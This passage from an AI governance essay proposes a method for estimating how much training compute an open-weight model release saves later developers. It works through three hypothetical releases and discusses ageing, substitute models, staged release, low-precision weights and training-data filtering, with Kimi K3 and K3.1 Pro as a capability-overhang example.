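1. Choose a capability level that would be dangerous, and estimate F, the compute needed to reach it from scratch with current methods.
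2. List the routes open to a later developer (resuming, adapting, enlarging, upcycling, distilling) and drop any that cannot reach the level.
3. For each remaining route, multiply the release's sunk compute, S, by the share that experiments suggest developers recover, s.
4. Cap the result at R, the compute needed to reproduce the checkpoint today, and keep the largest figure.
5. Work out in the same way what the best weights already public would save, and call that X.
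6. Count the developers who can reach the level only with the new release, or estimate how much sooner they would get there.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

G = the largest value of min(s × S, R) over all usable routes

marginal saving = G − X, or zero if X is larger

A developer needs F − X without the release and F − G with it. If the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor g each year, a developer with a fixed budget reaches the level earlier by

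ln[(F − X) / (F − G)] / ln g years.

The first step is the weakest, because nobody knows how much compute a particular dangerous ability takes. The example below uses the EU's 1e25 FLOP threshold as a stand-in.

### Three releases compared

Suppose three developers each want to publish a model, and none of the models reaches the dangerous level:

- A large base model of 289 billion parameters. Its developer planned to use 1e25 FLOP, which is 20 tokens per parameter, and stopped halfway, at a constant learning rate.
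- A small finished assistant much like Llama 3 8B, which took 7.3e23 FLOP and could be matched today with 1.3e23.
- A strong assistant, a year old, which took 2e25 FLOP. Its design is outdated and takes a lot of compute to run, so others want it only as a teacher.

Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted scaling law predicts that the half-trained model would have a loss of 1.925 once the learning rate has decayed. An efficiently sized model would need about 4.9e24 FLOP to match that, so reproducing the checkpoint would take nearly as much compute as its developer used. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, resumed runs recovered up to 84% of the compute already used, and the table uses 80%.

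Later developers can't turn the small model into the target model, which has a predicted loss of 1.912. Safely doubling the small model's size would give it 16 billion parameters, and by the same law a model that size would never get below 1.953, however much text it was trained on. Upcycling doesn't help, because training from scratch does better at a budget this large. The small model remains useful for teaching other models or rewriting data.

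Reproducing the strong assistant would take about 8e24 FLOP if methods improve 2.5-fold a year. The table uses the 1% share from the earlier distillation example, but no experiment has measured that share for a student meant to outperform a teacher of this size.

| | Half-trained large model | Small finished model | Strong teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk compute (FLOP) | 5e24 | 7.3e23 | 2e25 |
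| Compute to reproduce it today (FLOP) | 4.9e24 | 1.3e23 | 8e24 |
| Best usable route | Resuming | Teaching or rewriting | Teaching |
| Share of sunk compute recovered | 80% | 18% at most | 1% |
| Saving towards the target (FLOP) | 4e24 | 1.3e23 at most | 2e23 |
| Saving as a share of from-scratch compute | 40% | 1.3% at most | 2% |
| Likely rank on a test of its answers | Third | Second | First |
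| Rank by saving | First | Third (probably) | Second (probably) |

The two rankings differ most for the half-trained model. It would probably come last on a test that grades answers, because the published version does not reliably follow instructions. But it saves at least 20 times as much compute as either of the others.

Suppose the best base model already public would save 1.5e24 FLOP towards the same target. The half-trained model's marginal saving is then 2.5e24 FLOP, worth about $6 million at the price used earlier. Developers with between 6e24 and 8.5e24 FLOP could reach the target only with the new release. A developer with a fixed budget would reach it 4 to 5 months sooner, and one whose budget grows fivefold a year about 7 weeks sooner. The small model's marginal saving is close to zero because there are many like it, and so is the strong teacher's if a comparable teacher is already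 public.

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations that had trained a model above 1e25 FLOP and fewer than 40 above 1e24, which leaves roughly 20 in between. If those were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the half-trained release would put about three of them within reach. The count is old and omits developers who keep their compute secret, so the true number is probably higher.

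The ranking depends on the assumption that nobody wants to continue training the strong assistant. If its design were worth keeping, the assistant could save up to 8e24 FLOP and would rank first on both measures.

### The case for counting

The main argument for counting the saving is that a large, undertrained model can do badly on a test of its answers and still save a later developer most of the compute used to train it.

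Better testing would catch part of this. An evaluator could finish the checkpoint before grading it by lowering the learning rate and fine-tuning briefly. The Allen Institute's final stage for its 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used less than 4% extra compute and raised its benchmark scores a great deal. A finished version of the half-trained model would look about as capable as an efficient model trained with 4.9e24 FLOP, well ahead of the small assistant. It would still be below the danger line, and the evaluator would not learn from the test that a developer could cross that line with 6e24 FLOP instead of 1e25.

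*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term capability overhang for cases where improvements after release take a model well beyond what its safety evaluation found. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be a real example. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government evaluators, jointly tested K3 before its weights came out in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put its hacking ability significantly below that of the latest frontier models. Three months after the weights came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built by training K3 much further. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

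Anyone who downloaded K3 had the same weights to start from, but not Moonshot's data, staff or chips. The more compute Moonshot added, the fewer outsiders could do something similar.

### Ageing and growing budgets

The most common objection is that the saving disappears quickly. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) values a stolen model by the training it saves the thief, and estimates that this value falls about fourfold a year from cheaper hardware and better algorithms combined.

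Epoch AI argues that if training budgets grow by a factor r each year, all earlier runs together add up to at most 1/(r − 1) of the latest one. At 4.2-fold annual growth, that is about 31%, so even perfect reuse of every earlier model would make the latest run equivalent to only 1.3 times its own compute. Accounting for algorithmic progress lowers this to 1.1 times.

This limit applies to a developer who keeps up with the growth. Someone with a small budget can download a model that took far more compute than they will ever have, so their ratio can be much higher. In the worked example, the ratio is 1e25 / 6e24, or about 1.7. A release is also most likely to push small developers, rather than large ones, over a threshold.

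The saving in this example shrinks as the checkpoint ages. If training methods become 2.5 times as efficient over a year, training to the target from scratch would then take 4e24 FLOP. Finishing the old checkpoint would still take 6e24 if none of the new methods worked on it, so the release would save nothing. To save anything, the later developer must get more than a 1.5-fold gain from the new methods while continuing the old model. Better data would carry over, but a new architecture mostly would not. A threshold that counts the saving should therefore measure it in the first months after release.

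### Substitutes and small steps

Many strong open-weight models are already available. Kimi K3 has 2.7 trillion parameters and DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro with nearly twice the compute used for the half-trained model in the example, so a developer who can download V4 Pro has little use for the half-trained model unless its design or data are better. Subtracting X in step 5 accounts for this and would probably bring the marginal saving close to zero for most releases today.

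The subtraction can also miss a large saving that builds up in small steps, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five releases in a row each cut the compute still needed by 15%, each would stay under a 20% limit, but together they would cut it by 56%. Tse and colleagues raise the same worry about risk in general and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A regulator could also fix the baseline for a year at a time and count all of that year's releases against it.

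### Evidence from small runs

The half-trained model in the example took about 300 times as much compute as the largest published experiment that continued a checkpoint and compared it with training from scratch. The share of compute recovered might be quite different at that scale. In the same experiments by Wen and colleagues, runs with a less suitable learning-rate schedule recovered only about 20%. At 20%, the half-trained model would save 1e24 FLOP, less than the public alternative would save, so its marginal saving would be zero.

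Moonshot and DeepSeek have continued training their own models at industrial scale, so the method works on large models. But they had everything from the first run, and neither published a comparison with a model trained from scratch. For the example, the estimated saving ranges from zero to about 2.5e24 FLOP. The original developer could narrow this range if it has trained past the checkpoint, because it already knows how its loss fell afterwards. It could resume from the published weights alone for a few percent of the run and measure how far the resumed model is behind the original. This test would take far less compute than training a comparison model from scratch.

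### Research, competition and who gets the credit

Saving compute is also one of the main reasons to publish weights. Tse and colleagues list it among the benefits of openness, and Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million at the cloud prices of the time, which most universities could not afford. Intermediate checkpoints are especially useful for research on how models learn. A threshold that treated every saved FLOP as a harm would penalise the releases that help small developers and researchers most. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that the benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous.

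Counting only the compute saved towards a dangerous level resolves most of this problem. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, one of the largest models with public intermediate checkpoints, took 1.3e24 FLOP to train. Even if a later developer recovered all of that compute, it would save only 13% of a 1e25 FLOP run. A 20% limit would therefore not restrict the series, but a 5% limit would. Choosing the limit means deciding how much research to give up for how much delay. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and neither does this calculation.

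Attribution is easier if the developer forecasts a model's marginal saving at the time of release. Moonshot trained K2 and then K2.5, and Cursor built Composer 2 on K2.5. Crediting K2.5 with all the compute in its weights would count K2's half twice, once for each release. A forecast would count only what K2.5 added, because K2 was already public. It would also avoid the need to trace a finished model back through its ancestors, which would be almost impossible for models that companies keep private. Forecasting is still difficult because the developer has to guess who will use the weights, and the same weights save a newcomer a lot of compute but save nothing for a company with a better model.

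### How release choices change the saving

A developer who decides to publish still has choices that change the saving, though some of them matter less than they seem to.

A base model gives later developers the most flexible starting point, but it looks weaker on tests than a chat version. A chat version includes post-training that a later developer may not want. Nearly all the reuse experiments started from base models, so it is unknown how much of the saving is lost by starting from a chat version.

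Wang and colleagues enlarged checkpoints from before and after the learning rate was lowered, and found that lowering it improves a model's scores far more than its value as a starting point. Releasing either checkpoint alone therefore helps other developers nearly as much as releasing both.

**Optimiser state.** Withholding it barely reduces the saving, because a short warm-up replaces it.

Releasing weights at low numerical precision could reduce the saving somewhat, although further training would probably repair part of the damage. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. That is 4 bits for each of its roughly 2.8 trillion parameters, while developers usually train with 16 or more. Rounding a weight to one of 16 evenly spaced values, spread over five standard deviations, shifts it by about 10% of a standard deviation. When Wang and colleagues copied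 experts, they used noise of only 1% of a standard deviation, and they warn that too much noise may be harmful.

K3's licence puts commercial obligations on companies above a certain size that sell access to the model, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* explains. Kapoor and colleagues note that restrictions on use are hard to enforce, so a licence does the least to restrain the people a safety threshold is meant to guard against.

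Delaying a release reduces the compute it can save for every later developer. At a 2.5-fold yearly improvement, waiting six months lowers the maximum saving by 37%. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.ai staged its GLM-5.3 release, giving access first to security partners, then to wider users through an API, and releasing the weights last. Z.ai did this to check for dangerous uses, but the delay also reduces the compute that the weights can save.

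### Removing dangerous data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reports that the company removed data related to cyberattacks before the open release so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's hacking test, a version trained with that data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, the best open model in the comparison, solved 85.7%. Removing the data therefore took K3.1 Pro from above V4.1-Flash to below it. Moonshot's decision was a judgement about the marginal risk of the model as released.

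The cut was partial even on those terms, since K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the unfiltered version's gain over K3. Filtering training data can make it harder to restore a dangerous skill with a little further training, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough data and compute can undo any safeguard.

The filter also barely changes how much compute a later developer saves. Nearly all of K3.1 Pro's training went into general language, knowledge and programming, which the developer inherits whether or not the hacking data were included.
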